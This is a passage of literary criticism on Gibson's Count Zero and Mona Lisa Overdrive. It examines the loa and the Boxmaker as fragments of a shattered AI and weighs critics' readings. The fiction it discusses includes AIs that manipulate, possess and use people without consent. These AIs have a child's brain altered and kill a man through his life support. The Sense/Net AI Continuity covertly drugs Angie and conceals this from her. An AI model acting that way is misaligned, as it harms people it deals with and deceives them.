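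Virek's death also saves Marly. She has reached the maker of the boxes in an abandoned orbital station, and Paco has threatened to empty it of air unless she lets his men in within an hour. He then reappears on the screen, announces that Virek is dead and ends her contract. She has never dealt with the loa and doesn't know that they saved her.

There is little evidence that the loa planned all this from the beginning and put biosoft and the boxes into the world as bait for Virek. Two men living on the station were selling the boxes to support themselves, and the maker says only that it may be doing the others' bidding. Samedi reached Virek through Bobby, who got into the park by accident.

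| What the loa did | What they gained | What it cost people | Who consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed Mitchell the discoveries behind biosoft | Somebody able to build what they wanted in a living brain | Mitchell's daughter, and in the end his life | Mitchell, if Turner's deduction is right |
| Had the vévé put into Angie's brain | A horse who can enter the matrix unaided | Angie's home and father; several companies' agents hunt her | Angie did not; her father lied to her |
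| Saved Bobby from the ice, through Angie or by her own choice | Nothing they mention, though Samedi later speaks through him | Nothing, to Bobby | Nobody asked him, but he wanted to live |
| Rode Angie and ordered Turner to New York | Angie in the hands of the houngans | Terror and exhaustion for Angie, who arrives in the middle of a siege | Angie did not; Turner obeys, and was already protecting her |
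| Used Jackie as a horse and messenger | A trained servant who gets their friends to open the door | Jackie dies | Jackie did, both to serving and to the last trip |
| Killed Virek through Bobby | Revenge, and the end of a dangerous rival | Virek's life; for a moment, Bobby's voice | Bobby called for help, though not for this |

Csicsery-Ronay finds the matrix of *Count Zero* freer than that of *Neuromancer*, with "fewer offers that can't be refused". This is true of Jackie, who serves a loa as her religion has taught her to, and of Turner, who could have driven west, but not of Angie, who matters more to the loa than anyone else in the book and was never given a choice.

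The loa pay close attention to people, so they are not indifferent in the sense of taking no notice. Csicsery-Ronay calls the machines in *Neuromancer* indifferent, and he thinks they care little about the humans they employ. The loa follow particular people across a continent, remember who belongs to whom, and kill over an injury, but none of this amounts to caring how Angie's life turns out.

### Spirits, mermaids, viruses and God

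Four characters offer an explanation of what the loa are. Beauvoir is the believer among them, though a cautious one. He serves the loa, calls them by their names and acts on what they tell him, but to Bobby he defends Vodou mainly as a way of talking about events. Some readers have blurred his position by attributing Lucas's lines to him. SuperSummary, for example, credits him with Lucas's comparison of Jackie to a deck, which goes further than Beauvoir does because it is a technical description that could stand by itself.

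The houngans' theory has one practical success. Legba tells Jackie that the Virgin is coming, and she arrives. This is good evidence that Jackie is in touch with something well informed, but it doesn't show that her source is a spirit, since any being steering Angie towards the club could have sent the same message.

The Finn thinks the matrix produces things like the loa. He grants that cyberspace is "just a tailored hallucination we all agreed to have", but says anyone who goes in knows it is a whole universe. He adds that it gets a little more crowded every year. Rudy Rucker, a novelist and friend of Gibson's, copied out this passage when he reread the trilogy in 2023 and wondered whether self-perpetuating patterns could take form in the real internet.

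The Finn also suspects that the houngans gave old names to something new. His evidence is that ten years ago, the best hackers would have thought you were crazy if you had told them you talked with ghosts in the matrix. The two machines merged seven years before the story, which fits his suspicion. A believer could answer that the loa moved into the matrix when it became fit to live in. But the date also counts against the Finn's comparison of the voices to mermaids in a sea of silicon, because the matrix existed long before anyone heard voices in it, so something must have changed.

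Jammer is the only one of the four to propose a technical cause. He guesses that either the loa are virus programs that have got loose, copied themselves and grown clever, or artificial intelligences have found a way to split off parts of themselves into the matrix. He doesn't much care which is right.

Wigan Ludgate, known as the Wig, believes that the loa are God. A former hacker, he spent a week robbing bank accounts in the poorest parts of Africa, where the computers were old and badly defended. The thefts helped to bring down three governments. He retired to Cannes and watched the starving on a small television for two years. At some point he became convinced that "God lived in cyberspace, or perhaps that cyberspace was God". He now lives in the station where Marly finds the boxes' maker, which houses the Tessier-Ashpools' old computer cores. Buyers sometimes pay him for the boxes in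 software. According to Jones, the young fugitive who helps him, Ludgate loads it into the cores because God likes to talk to Himself. He then sells the empty media.

Ludgate's claim that "cyberspace was God" is close to what the merged mind told Case about itself, though Ludgate is mad and nobody in the novel takes his theology seriously. His remark about God talking to Himself also fits, if the software really does come from other pieces of the same mind. Some software goes the other way, including the program that nearly killed Bobby, which reached the houngans from Ludgate, who sold it.

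The maker of the boxes gives the book's own answer. It tells Marly that it was once everywhere in the matrix but then broke apart, and that its other selves plot with men, who imagine them to be gods. This supports the second of Jammer's guesses, except that he pictures separate machines each sending out a part of itself, while the maker describes a single mind that broke.

Csicsery-Ronay says the novel only implies this origin for the loa. That is true at least for the characters, because Marly hears the explanation but has no reason to connect it with Vodou, and Beauvoir, Jammer and the Finn never hear it. The reader has more evidence, because the speaker has no motive to lie and its story agrees with the date the Finn gives.

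SuperSummary calls the loa emergent AIs that appear as spirits, but its comments on Virek's death say that the novel presents "literal intrusions of myth into technology" and that new technologies give older powers somewhere to live. To support the second reading, a loa would have to do something that a program couldn't, and it is hard to find a case. The loa ride Angie through her implant and Bobby while he is in the matrix, and they kill Virek through the machines that keep him alive. Jackie hears Legba in a trance, but she had just been in the matrix with Bobby, so a program could have reached her there. The closest case is when the loa find Angie on a country road, far from any terminal. Gibson never explains how the signal gets to her.

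The novel nearly settles where the loa came from but leaves open what the houngans should call them. The maker's remark about men and their gods is hardly neutral, since it comes from a fragment that the other fragments won't speak to.

### Why make deals at all?

John Christie doubts that the language of spirits can explain what the machines want. He asks what people have to offer the loa and why the loa wish to "ride Angie's consciousness to the cities of men".

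Turner learns on the train what people can offer the loa. In the one bargain whose terms the novel reveals, the loa receive a child's brain. People can also do things for them that they apparently can't do for themselves. The loa need a surgeon to make the implant, a driver to get Angie across the country and somebody inside the club to open the door. Samedi strikes Virek only when a living person has fallen into Virek's simulation.

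Csicsery-Ronay says of the loa that "they seem to require the deals they make", and this list supports him. Elsewhere in the same essay he agrees with Christie that it is never clear what the loa might gain from dealing with the human world. Both remarks can be true, because the loa need Mitchell to get Angie and Turner to keep her, but nobody explains what they need Angie for.

Legba says he wants to move among the towns of men. This doesn't explain why he needs to possess anyone, since Wintermute reached people by ringing pay phones and appearing on screens, and nothing in *Count Zero* suggests that the fragments have lost these abilities. They could have directed Turner to New York more easily by telephone. The loa may want to be in a place as a person is, with a body, but when they possess Angie they don't eat or dance as loa do at a Haitian ceremony. They speak through her to claim her,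 give directions and order a killing.

The loa's obscurity suits the characters, who have to act on orders they can't interpret. But it justifies Legba's cryptic manner better than it justifies leaving the loa's purpose unexplained. The loa hand over a revolutionary technology, have a child's brain altered and help start a small war over her, so a reader may fairly expect to learn why.

The ending widens the gap. Beauvoir invites Angie to live in the Projects, where his people can teach her about her abilities, and Turner agrees that she will be safest there. Two years later she is on a Greek island, training as a star of simstim, an entertainment that lets the audience share a performer's sensations. Bobby is there too because her contract includes him. Csicsery-Ronay had expected her biosoft to bridge cyberspace and humanity in some way, and he asks what the spirits' victory was for. The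 loa don't appear in the chapter, and *Count Zero* ends without showing why they might have wanted Angie as a horse.

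## The Boxmaker, the fragment that makes art

Marly Krushkhova finds a fragment of the merged mind in the old computer cores of Tessier-Ashpool S.A., now derelict in high orbit. Critics call it the Boxmaker. It has no horse and gives no orders. Its body is a construction remote, a robot for building in space, which somebody has welded to the inside of an enormous dome and wired to the cores. *Alive in the Now* (LaFarge, 2017), an essay on works of art in science fiction, describes dozens of arms tipped with tools, reaching for whatever floats past.

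Most of what floats past once belonged to the family. Rucker quotes part of the inventory: a yellowing kid glove, the stopper from a perfume bottle, an armless doll with a porcelain face, a gold-fitted pen, a silk cravat and some pieces of circuit board. The arms pick out some of these things and fit them together in boxes.

Wigan Ludgate, who believes the matrix is God, and his helper Jones share the station with the Boxmaker. By the novel's account, the entity Ludgate worships has broken into fragments, and the Boxmaker is one of them. The boxes it makes pay for his supplies.

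### Cornell's boxes

Joseph Cornell (1903–1972) was an American artist who arranged found objects in small glass-fronted cases. Varnelis (2023), in *art and the boxmaker*, compares these with the cabinets of curiosities that wealthy and learned Europeans once filled with shells, horns and stuffed crocodiles. The cabinets were meant to cause wonder, and they also showed their owners' wealth and reach. Cornell bought cast-offs in New York junk shops, while the Boxmaker uses those of a very rich family, which Varnelis thinks brings it closer to the old cabinets than to Cornell.

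Marly first sees one of the boxes in Virek's simulation of the Güell Park. The box holds a slender bone from a bird's wing, three old circuit boards, a ball of white clay, a scrap of blackened lace and a length of what she takes to be human wrist bone, with a scorched implant set into it. She thinks of it as "a universe, a poem". Virek later sends her holograms of seven boxes, and she wonders how anyone could have arranged such garbage so that it "caught at the heart", then remembers that Cornell had done it.

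Marly has a painful reason to think of Cornell, because she lost her gallery job over a forged Cornell that her former lover Alain had used her to pass off. The box Gibson describes doesn't fit LaFarge's and Varnelis's view that the Boxmaker's work is also forgery. Nobody could sell a bone with a computer implant in it as the work of a man who died in 1972, and Virek never takes it for a Cornell.

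Alain also knows something about where the boxes come from. Marly finds him murdered, searches the flat and discovers a set of orbital coordinates. She slips away from Virek's men and pays a tug pilot in cash to take her there, but Virek contacts her on the way and tells her he knows where she is going.

Gibson described this journey more grandly in a 1989 interview with Darren Wershler-Henry. He said Marly reaches the heart of the map through her own intellect and her understanding of the art, and there "gets an audience with God, essentially". Her eye for the boxes does get her the job, and it keeps her looking when she might have taken Virek's money and stopped, but the address comes from a dead man's flat.

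### What the Boxmaker tells Marly

While it works, the Boxmaker tells Marly that it came into being there, and that for a bright time without duration it was everywhere. That time broke because the mirror was flawed, and now it is only one. Other scattered fragments of itself exist, but they will not speak to it, and it thinks them vain, like children or like men. They send it new things, although it prefers the old ones, and it says that perhaps it does their bidding. They also plot with men, and men imagine that they are gods.

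The Boxmaker is the first speaker in *Count Zero* who claims to have been the merged mind and to have gone through its end. Everyone else who explains the beings in the matrix does so from outside. The Finn and Jammer are guessing, Beauvoir relies on his tradition, and the loa never mention where they came from. The Boxmaker's wording supports its claim. When Case asked the merged mind where being the matrix got it, part of the answer was "Everywhere", and the Boxmaker uses the same word for its former state when talking to a woman who has never heard of Case.

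The account is very short and comes from a single witness, the Boxmaker. Its image of a flawed mirror hardly explains what caused the breakup, and it gives no date and says nothing about the mind in the Centauri system. It doesn't know whether it is working for the other fragments. Csicsery-Ronay lists what the novel leaves unexplained here, including how Virek knew that the boxes had anything to do with biosoft, why the other fragments sent biosoft to the Boxmaker, and why they refuse to speak to it.

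The Boxmaker's account of the loa is unflattering and may also be unfair to the houngans. Its claim that the other fragments plot with men fits everything the reader has learned about Christopher Mitchell. But it attributes their divinity entirely to human imagination, even though the voice that comes from Bobby's mouth calls itself Samedi. Whoever first called the fragments loa, the fragments now use the names themselves, so the believers are at most accepting what the loa tell them.

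LaFarge treats the Boxmaker as the merged machine itself, which has learned to make art since *Neuromancer*. The Boxmaker's speech counts against this, because it says that it is now only one and that there are others. The mistake is easy to make because the Boxmaker also says that *it* was everywhere, as if it were the merged machine's heir and the loa were only pieces that broke off. Legba, one of the loa, could presumably make the same claim.

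### A machine that asks for nothing

Unlike the loa, the Boxmaker offers Marly no bargain and gives her no errand. It doesn't ask her to protect it from her employer, Virek, though it knows what he wants. It tells her that he imagines he can code his personality into its fabric and longs to be what it once was, but that at best he could hope to resemble the least of its broken selves.

Marly thinks the Boxmaker is unhappy because its boxes are so sad. It corrects her: "My songs are of time and distance. The sadness is in you." It tells her to watch its arms, because there is only the dance. It admits to only one preference, for old things over new.

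Before Marly leaves, the Boxmaker makes a box out of her leather jacket and the contents of her purse. The critic John Christie reads this as a moment of grace, in which the machine gives order to the fragments of a broken life. Marly feels the same way. But anything a visitor lets go of in the weightless dome joins the swarm of floating objects, and the arms may have used her jacket as they would have used a glove or a spoon.

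Christie finds the Boxmaker's motives as unclear as the loa's. He asks why a machine should care about expressing time and distance, and suggests, "It simply may have nothing better to do." This complaint seems to me weaker than the one against the loa, because the Boxmaker hasn't altered anyone's brain, and many human artists would also have trouble explaining why they care about what they express.

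The Boxmaker comes closer to strict indifference than any other machine in the first two novels. It wishes people no harm but cares little what becomes of them. Yet it answers Marly's questions patiently, and it does her more good than the loa do Angie, apparently without trying to.

The Boxmaker's detachment leaves it helpless. When Paco threatens the station, it does nothing to save itself or the three people with it, and they all survive because Samedi kills Virek. Csicsery-Ronay says that its art therefore exists "on sufferance". Had the loa been a little slower, he argues, the boxes might have ended up as ornate circuitry in Virek's project, like the jewelled head through which 3Jane spoke the password. This conflates the boxes with their maker, since Virek wanted to move into the maker and used the boxes only to trace it. But he is right that the Boxmaker, which makes no deals, owes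 its survival to a fragment that does.

### Is it art?

Lance Olsen calls the boxes "fake art" in his 1992 book on Gibson, which Csicsery-Ronay quotes at length. Olsen thinks the machine imitates Cornell while feeling almost nothing, and that creation has become an automatic process whose mass-produced results men like Alain can make money from.

Csicsery-Ronay answers that Olsen has several facts wrong. The machine doesn't mass-produce the boxes, since each one is unique, and it doesn't make them for sale or care what happens to them afterwards. It also isn't imitating Cornell in any damaging sense. A machine that isn't Cornell could hardly make real Cornells, so it makes its own boxes, which remind Marly of his. Csicsery-Ronay doesn't see why the artist has to have feelings so long as the viewer does. The Surrealists, who influenced Cornell, treated even a chance combination of objects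 as art if it had the effect of art. And if the boxes are fakes then Marly is a fool, which is hard to reconcile with Gibson's sympathetic portrayal of her.

The last of these arguments is the weakest, because a novelist can sympathise with a character who is wrong. The point about feeling is stronger, and the scene in the dome supports it. LaFarge suggests that the Boxmaker has passed a kind of Turing test by moving people emotionally. In the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, a machine counts as thinking if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The scene is more impressive than this comparison implies, because the judge in a Turing test must not know which party is the machine, and Marly weeps even though she can see the machine's arms at work.

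"You are someone else's collage," Marly tells the Boxmaker. "Your maker is the artist." Someone welded the machine to the dome, wired it to the traces of memory and left a family's belongings for it to sort, and she knows of no more extraordinary work. Varnelis accepts this and identifies the artist as 3Jane, the last of the family, whom he calls Lady Jane. He regards the Boxmaker as a device limited to one task, much like the image generator Midjourney, which he used to make pictures of Cornell boxes that never existed.

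LaFarge offers a better comparison in the Meta-matics, drawing machines that the Swiss sculptor Jean Tinguely built in the 1950s. Each drawing was different, depending on the settings, the pen and the paper. On a traditional view of art as the expression of feeling, Tinguely's machines are the artworks and their drawings are merely art-like. Marly thinks roughly the same about the dome and the boxes. But LaFarge adds that the Boxmaker may have abilities that nobody designed and enough of a self to count as an artist.

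The Boxmaker seems to be more than a device limited to one task. Whoever set up the dome supplied the arms and the debris, but the mind in the cores had already been part of something far larger. It remembers that and has an opinion of the other fragments, which a single-task device would not. It also does its own selecting, whereas Varnelis admits that he picked out the Midjourney pictures worth keeping in his project.

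Csicsery-Ronay then criticizes the boxes himself. The novel depends on their being great art, he argues, but Gibson can only tell us that they are. Marly "can only admire" them, and the reader, who sees only a list of objects, has to take her admiration on trust. He thinks Gibson does much better elsewhere in the book, in a scene that no character describes as moving. Turner and Angie walk through Dupont Circle in Washington past blankets spread with junk for sale, including battered artificial limbs, dog tags in a fishbowl, and a wastebasket printed with the face of a president whose name Turner can almost remember.

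He is just as critical of the supposed purity of the boxes, which Marly believes stand outside the art market. They are part of that market, or neither Alain nor Virek would have heard of them. The market in *Count Zero* is grim. Investors trade shares in an artist's work while the originals sit in vaults, and conservative banks buy *Katatonenkunst*, the art of catatonics, which consists of stained cardboard that someone has stabbed repeatedly. Csicsery-Ronay grants Olsen that a detached, "autistic" machine artist fits the fashions of its time rather well. After her epiphany, Marly goes back to dealing in art.

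### Gibson's method, and his penance

Christie also thinks the Boxmaker makes most sense as Gibson's picture of his own writing, which strings together fragments that each suggest a larger world. A reader of *Count Zero* gets a brand name or a piece of slang and has to imagine the rest, as Marly does with a scrap of lace. Gibson more or less confirmed this in the 1989 interview. He called the Cornell material "the key to the whole fucking thing" and said people would miss it without a serious background in art. He explained that a writer begins with nothing in him to make a book out of, so he grabs "little hunks of kipple", meaning junk, and fits them together. Then he laughed and said it had seemed profound at the time, but he could no longer remember how it worked.

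Csicsery-Ronay adds that if the Boxmaker represents Gibson, Marly must be his ideal reader, who knows nothing about technology and responds to everything. She is also a passive reader, and he suspects it is not a coincidence that Gibson made her a woman. LaFarge similarly objects that the novel gives Marly intuition but leaves making art to others.

This reading of the Boxmaker belongs to a larger argument, which Csicsery-Ronay opens with the sentence "*Count Zero* is penance for *Neuromancer*." He holds that Gibson wanted the first novel to question a world in which people give up their bodies and affections for the thrill of the matrix, but made that world irresistible. In *Neuromancer*, Case merges with the virus he is steering and the two AIs merge with each other. So in *Count Zero* Gibson breaks things up. The merged mind is in pieces, the story has three strands that barely touch,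 and the characters want to get home or look at something beautiful, whereas Case wanted to escape his flesh. The Boxmaker, which makes single objects that nobody can enter, replaces the AI Neuromancer, which could store the dead and copy them without limit. Only the villain, Virek, still wants the old kind of fusion.

The substitutions are too regular to be accidental, but calling them "penance" assumes a motive. Gibson himself gave a humbler one, that he was learning to draw characters. Csicsery-Ronay doesn't think the penance worked. The boxes and the loa are supposed to stand for a freedom that resists the thriller, but it takes a thriller's last-minute killing to rescue the boxes. He concludes that the book makes one "think more fondly of the sin than of the atonement".

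The Boxmaker's speech complicates the thesis that the break-up is a liberation. The Boxmaker is the only fragment that talks about the break-up, and it remembers being whole as "the bright time." Csicsery-Ronay notes that Gibson ends up mourning the fusion he meant to renounce, and attributes this to overshooting. But the Boxmaker says it isn't sad, and it doesn't try to put the merged mind back together.

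## How Mona Lisa Overdrive explains the break-up (1988)

At the start of *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, Angie Mitchell is the biggest simstim star of the entertainment company Sense/Net and has lost touch with the loa. She has left a drug clinic early to live alone in a beach house at Malibu. Her drug dulled her feelings and shut the spirits out. As she walks on the beach, she is reached by Mamman Brigitte, a loa who in Haiti is Baron Samedi's wife and shares the cemeteries with him. Brigitte warns her that enemies are plotting against her and that a *coup-poudre*, a sorcerer's poison, has altered the vévés in her brain. Angie finds a hidden supply of the drug and destroys it.

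Much later, the loa tell her what the drug was for. It contained tiny machines meant to redraw the vévés, according to SuperSummary's *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, a plot summary of the novel. The scheme came from Continuity, Sense/Net's artificial intelligence, which worked through the company's executives and wanted a star it could control. HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (16)*, a short notice of the novel, describes Continuity as the company's most important decision-maker.

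Angie hears two explanations of the beings in the matrix. The first comes from Continuity, before she knows that it tried to cut her off from them, and the second from one of the beings.

### Continuity's two stories

People who work in the matrix use the phrase "When It Changed" for the moment the matrix became aware of itself. This is also the title of a well-known 1972 story by Joanna Russ, in which men from Earth land on a planet where women have lived without men for centuries. Gibson may not have had the story in mind, but his change also involves a stranger.

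Angie asks Continuity about the phrase "When It Changed". Kim (2006) quotes the middle of their conversation in *Death by Computer*, a short essay written for a course at Brown University. Continuity treats When It Changed as a "mythform", a pattern that many stories share, and says it usually takes one of two forms. In one, beings live in the matrix, or perhaps visit it, and resemble the "hidden people" of folklore, the elves and fairies who live alongside humans and mostly keep out of sight. In the other, people believe the matrix itself is all-knowing, all-powerful and beyond understanding.

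Angie asks whether this means that the matrix is God. Continuity replies that it would be more accurate to say that the matrix "has a God", because the being's knowledge and power are supposed to stop where the matrix stops. Angie objects that a being with limits isn't omnipotent. Continuity agrees and adds that the story doesn't make the being immortal, though people in Angie's culture would expect a supreme being to be. Cyberspace, it says, exists "by virtue of human agency", so far as it can be said to exist.

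Wigan Ludgate, the mad hacker of *Count Zero*, could not decide whether God lived in cyberspace or was cyberspace. The merged mind had told Case that it *was* the matrix, but Continuity's wording, which implies that the mind lived in the matrix, fits the break-up better. If the mind had been the network itself, people would almost certainly have noticed it breaking up. Yet nobody in *Count Zero* mentions the network ever failing, and the banks and power companies still have their places in it.

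The limits Continuity lists are less secure than they sound, because nearly everything in Gibson's world is connected to the matrix, and a being with power only there can still affect the physical world. Kim asks whether the being's power stops at the matrix, given that Bobby Newmark can control physical craft from inside cyberspace. Near the end of the novel, Bobby hijacks a cargo drone and destroys an attacking vehicle with it. Earlier, the merged mind had affected Case's brain chemistry, and Samedi had killed Virek through his life-support system.

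Kim's point about immortality is stronger. Kim reasons that anything in cyberspace must exist on a physical device, and asks whether cyberspace's God could therefore be destroyed. The trilogy at least partly answers this. The Boxmaker, the fragment in the orbital station, would have died if Virek's men had wrecked its computer cores. The merged mind was spread over far more machines and would have been much harder to kill from outside, but it broke up anyway.

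Kim also wonders how a God can be a God if its existence depends on something people built. This is a serious problem for a creator but much less of one for a loa, because the loa of Haiti depend on people to feed them and their followers don't think less of them for it. Continuity's remark about Angie's "particular culture" is compatible with this view. The being in Continuity's second story has great power in its own domain, depends on human beings and may die, so it resembles Legba or Ogou more than Gran Met.

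Kim's essay treats the God of the second story as the power that has influenced Angie's life, but her dealings have been with the hidden people of the first. Continuity presents the two stories as separate and does not endorse either. When Angie asks whether Continuity would be part of such a being, it says yes, but that it would not necessarily know. It says it does not know whether it is, and does not rule out the possibility. It then tells her that both stories are versions of When It Changed and are about fifteen years old.

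The date is the most useful thing Angie learns from it. *Mona Lisa Overdrive* takes place about fifteen years after *Neuromancer*, so both stories began around when Wintermute and Neuromancer merged. This agrees with the Finn's looser dating.

The rest of what Continuity tells Angie is folklore. It doesn't mention that it took the loa seriously enough to have her drugged. If the loa are right about the drug, Continuity is calmly explaining a myth to her while trying to silence the loa, the myth's main characters.

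### What the loa tells her

Bobby has been investigating When It Changed for himself. His body lies unconscious in a derelict factory in New Jersey, connected to the aleph, a storage device that holds a model of the matrix, and his mind is inside it. Slick Henry, a sculptor who has agreed to hide the body, enters the aleph and meets him there. According to SuperSummary, Bobby says that the Tessier-Ashpools' paired artificial intelligences merged, dissolved into the matrix, and broke into fragments when they encountered something else.

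The loa explains the break-up late in the book, while Angie is in a trance. It tells her that when the moment came, there was complete unity and a single consciousness, but there was also another. When Angie asks about this other, the loa replies that it speaks only of what it has known, and that only the one knew the other, and the one no longer exists. After the one came to know the other, the loa says, the centre failed and the fragments rushed apart, each seeking a form, as such things do. Of all the signs humans had stored, the patterns of Vodou suited the fragments' situation best.

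The loa calls the time of unity "the bright time," the same name the Boxmaker used when speaking to Marly Krushkhova. Angie has never met Marly, and the other fragments do not speak to the Boxmaker, so the shared phrase is good evidence that the loa and the Boxmaker remember the same event.

The Boxmaker and the loa differ over why the unity ended. The Boxmaker blames a flaw in the mirror, which sounds like something wrong with the merged mind from the start. The loa mentions no flaw and puts the failure after the meeting with the other. Both could be right. Neither speaker suggests it, but the encounter might have broken a mind that already had a weakness, perhaps because it was made by joining two others, one of which resisted until the last minute.

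According to SuperSummary, the matrix became sentient and perceived the other mind at the same moment, and the shock of the contact shattered it. The loa says only that the knowledge came before the failure. An instant shattering would also contradict *Neuromancer*. When the merged mind visits Case in his hotel suite, it has already found the other one, paid the crew and altered Turing's records, and it is calm, whole and pleased with itself. So either the merged mind broke up slowly, or knowing the other involved more than recognising it in some old recordings.

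An exchange of messages with Centauri might have been that further step, but at the speed of light it would have taken more than eight years. By the time of *Count Zero*, seven years after the merger, the fragments had already given Christopher Mitchell his discoveries. Unless the merged mind had a faster channel, it broke up before a reply could have reached it.

The loa is also a limited witness to the cause of the break-up. It says that only the one, the original whole, knew the other mind, so as a fragment it presumably knows of that mind only secondhand. Its testimony that a whole once existed and is now gone is much more reliable than its testimony about what the other mind did to that whole.

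Gibson's own comments do not explain what caused the break-up. He told Timothy Leary that the God-consciousness of the matrix failed to hold together, which describes the event but gives no mechanism. The same is true of the failing centre, an image that recalls W. B. Yeats's poem "The Second Coming", in which things fall apart because the centre cannot hold. Gibson planned no sequel to *Neuromancer*, so the loa's speech probably gives the Centauri signal a new role. The critic Gary Westfahl, quoted in Yadav's *Cyberpunk's not dead* (2023), complains that *Mona Lisa Overdrive* is largely occupied with "tying up loose ends from earlier novels". The speech fits that description, since it connects the last conversation of the first book with the spirits of the second in a few lines.

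### Why the fragments chose Vodou

Angie's informant gives only a thin reason why the fragments behave like loa. They had lost their shape, looked through everything people had recorded, and found that Vodou fitted. The essay *Ghost in the Machine* objected that the trilogy never makes the reason clear.

This reverses the sceptics' explanation in *Count Zero*. The Finn suspects that the houngans gave old names to something new, and the Boxmaker thinks that men imagine its other selves to be gods. According to the loa, the fragments modelled themselves on Vodou, so Beauvoir and Lucas, who were experts in the religion, correctly recognised Legba and Samedi.

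The loa doesn't say why Vodou fitted best, but a religion of many limited spirits suits a mind that has split into parts. A fragment that presented itself as the one God of Christianity would have been claiming to be the whole mind again.

The scene also resembles Gibson's own chance borrowing of Vodou from a magazine. His fragments search much more material, also choose Vodou, and give little more explanation than he did. Readers who think Gibson used Vodou as a mask for something else will find support in the speech, where a spirit describes its own religion as the most suitable pattern available.

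Yadav, whose thesis traces spiritual ideas through the trilogy, goes further and says that Beauvoir tells Bobby the loa's mythological appearance is purely metaphorical and does not represent what they really are. Beauvoir is more cautious, calling Vodou a structure for talking about events. The speech in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* also makes "purely metaphorical" hard to maintain. According to the loa, the fragments had no settled form before they took these ones, only a memory of having been part of something else, so there is no truer form behind Legba's.

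The novel explains less about what the loa want. When Angie asks whether they told her father what he needed to know to perfect biosoft, a loa answers that it was necessary but doesn't say for what. The critic John Christie complained that *Count Zero* never gives the machines a motive, and he could fairly say the same of this novel.

### Are the loa pieces of the merged mind?

Readers of *Count Zero* (1986) had to infer the break-up by connecting the Boxmaker's speech with what the houngans said about the loa. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive*, a loa tells Angie that it came from the scattering of a single consciousness. It has no obvious reason to invent this, since claiming that it had always been a god would impress her more than admitting that it was a fragment of something that failed.

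No single speaker in the trilogy tells the whole story. The loa never names Wintermute or Neuromancer to Angie. Bobby names the family's two machines, but he worked this out by investigating. Continuity gives the date but does not confirm that the event happened. The Boxmaker provides the link to the Tessier-Ashpools, since it came to be in their abandoned computer cores. Each account fills gaps in the others, and they agree on nearly everything except the cause. Together, they make the identification about as secure as anything in these novels that the narrator does not state directly.

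Yadav correctly describes the loa as artificial intelligences that emerged from the union of the two machines, but also says that the planetary mind left Earth at the end of *Neuromancer* and that the Boxmaker is the remnant of Wintermute it left behind. Nothing in the loa's speech suggests a departure. The merged mind no longer exists, and its pieces are still in the matrix. The Boxmaker remembers having been everywhere, so it must be a piece of the merged mind, not of Wintermute alone.

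Christopher Palmer, in an article that Yadav quotes, treats the loa as Angie's "prostheses" and as "internalised mentors or imaginary friends". This fits what Brigitte does for Angie on the beach, where Angie, lonely and coming off a drug, hears a voice that takes her side. It explains less well what Brigitte is, because an imaginary friend could tell Angie only what she already knew or guessed, and the loa know that Continuity was behind the drug. The drug's design also counts against Palmer's reading, because it worked by damaging the implant through which the loa reached her.

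Continuity is not part of the merged mind, according to the loa. The loa tells Angie that Continuity was made long after the bright time, is of another order, and came from the biosoft her father, Mitchell, developed. The fragments had given Mitchell the biosoft, so they indirectly made Continuity possible, and it then tried to take Angie, their horse, away from them. The loa regards Continuity as naive and doesn't claim to understand its motives. Continuity had suggested that it might belong to the God of the matrix without knowing it, but if the loa is right, that God had broken up before Continuity existed.

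### One speaker with several names

In *Count Zero*, the loa seem to be separate persons. Legba introduces Samedi as somebody else riding with him, and Samedi takes revenge for an injury to his cousin. The Boxmaker says its other selves won't talk to it, which implies they can at least choose whom to talk to.

The loa in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* makes this less certain. When Angie concludes that Bobby was right about When It Changed, the loa agrees only in a sense. It says it is at once Legba, Brigitte, and an aspect of the thing that bargained with her father and required him to draw the vévés in her head.

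Haitian Vodou does not quite account for this. A loa may have many forms, as Ezili does, but Legba and Brigitte are different spirits with different duties, and one loa would not normally claim to be both. The speaker may be one mind that uses several names, or a fragment that has partly rejoined others, so that the boundaries between them move. The second possibility better explains why the fragments in *Count Zero* can cooperate so well, quarrel with the Boxmaker, and still speak of each other as family. The novel leaves both possibilities open.

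In its last claim, the loa says that it is part of whatever dealt with Mitchell, so the party to the bargain was larger than the voice Angie is hearing. That party was most likely several fragments acting together. It might conceivably have been the merged mind before it broke up, though this would leave little time for the fragments to become the loa that Beauvoir and Lucas know.

The difference between persons and aspects matters to Angie in practice. If the loa are separate persons, she can be grateful to Brigitte for the warning on the beach and blame someone else for what happened to her as a child. Brigitte takes that option away. The voice that told Angie somebody had tampered with the vévés belongs to the same being, or company of beings, that had her father put them there.

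## The Centauri signal and the aleph

The loa told Angie that the merged mind broke up after it came to know an "other". She doesn't learn where this other was until the last chapter of *Mona Lisa Overdrive*. By then her body is dead and her recorded mind is inside the aleph, the storage device to which Bobby Newmark had connected himself.

### A toy universe

Gibson took the name from "The Aleph", a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges in which a man lying on a cellar floor in Buenos Aires sees a small bright sphere that contains every point in the world at once. Gibson's aleph is a flat grey device made of biochips. Gentry, the hacker who lives with Slick Henry in a derelict New Jersey building called Factory, finds out what it is by splicing it into his own equipment. According to SuperSummary, he recognises it as a store of almost infinite capacity containing a self-enclosed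 universe of data. Yadav describes the contents more cautiously, as an approximation of all of cyberspace.

Unlike the man in Borges's story, who sees the actual world, Bobby has only a copy, which will go out of date unless someone connects it to the matrix. *An Analysis of Selected "Cyberpunk" Works by William Gibson* (Blatchford, 2005) compares the aleph to what Josef Virek wanted in *Count Zero*, except that someone living in the aleph controls nothing outside it.

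Bobby stole the aleph, though Gibson doesn't say how. He lies on a stretcher with tubes in him, and he has paid people to hide him and keep him alive. HiLobrow calls him addicted, and Yadav thinks he appears permanently trapped. Neither description quite fits, because he arranged his own care and is using the time to map When It Changed, though he does seem in no hurry to come out. When Slick visits him in the aleph, Bobby offers him cognac but tells him he can't get drunk on it. Case turned down a similar life on the beach that the AI Neuromancer made for him, and Blatchford notices that what Case feared has become something to look forward to.

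The aleph belonged to 3Jane, who has died since *Neuromancer* and survives as a recording inside it. Her mother, Marie-France, had wanted the family's machines to give its members a kind of immortality, and 3Jane ended up with a small private version of that. Colin, a program that looks like a young Englishman and guides a Japanese girl named Kumiko, calls the aleph "a sort of toy universe", a very expensive pile of biochips that somebody had made to order.

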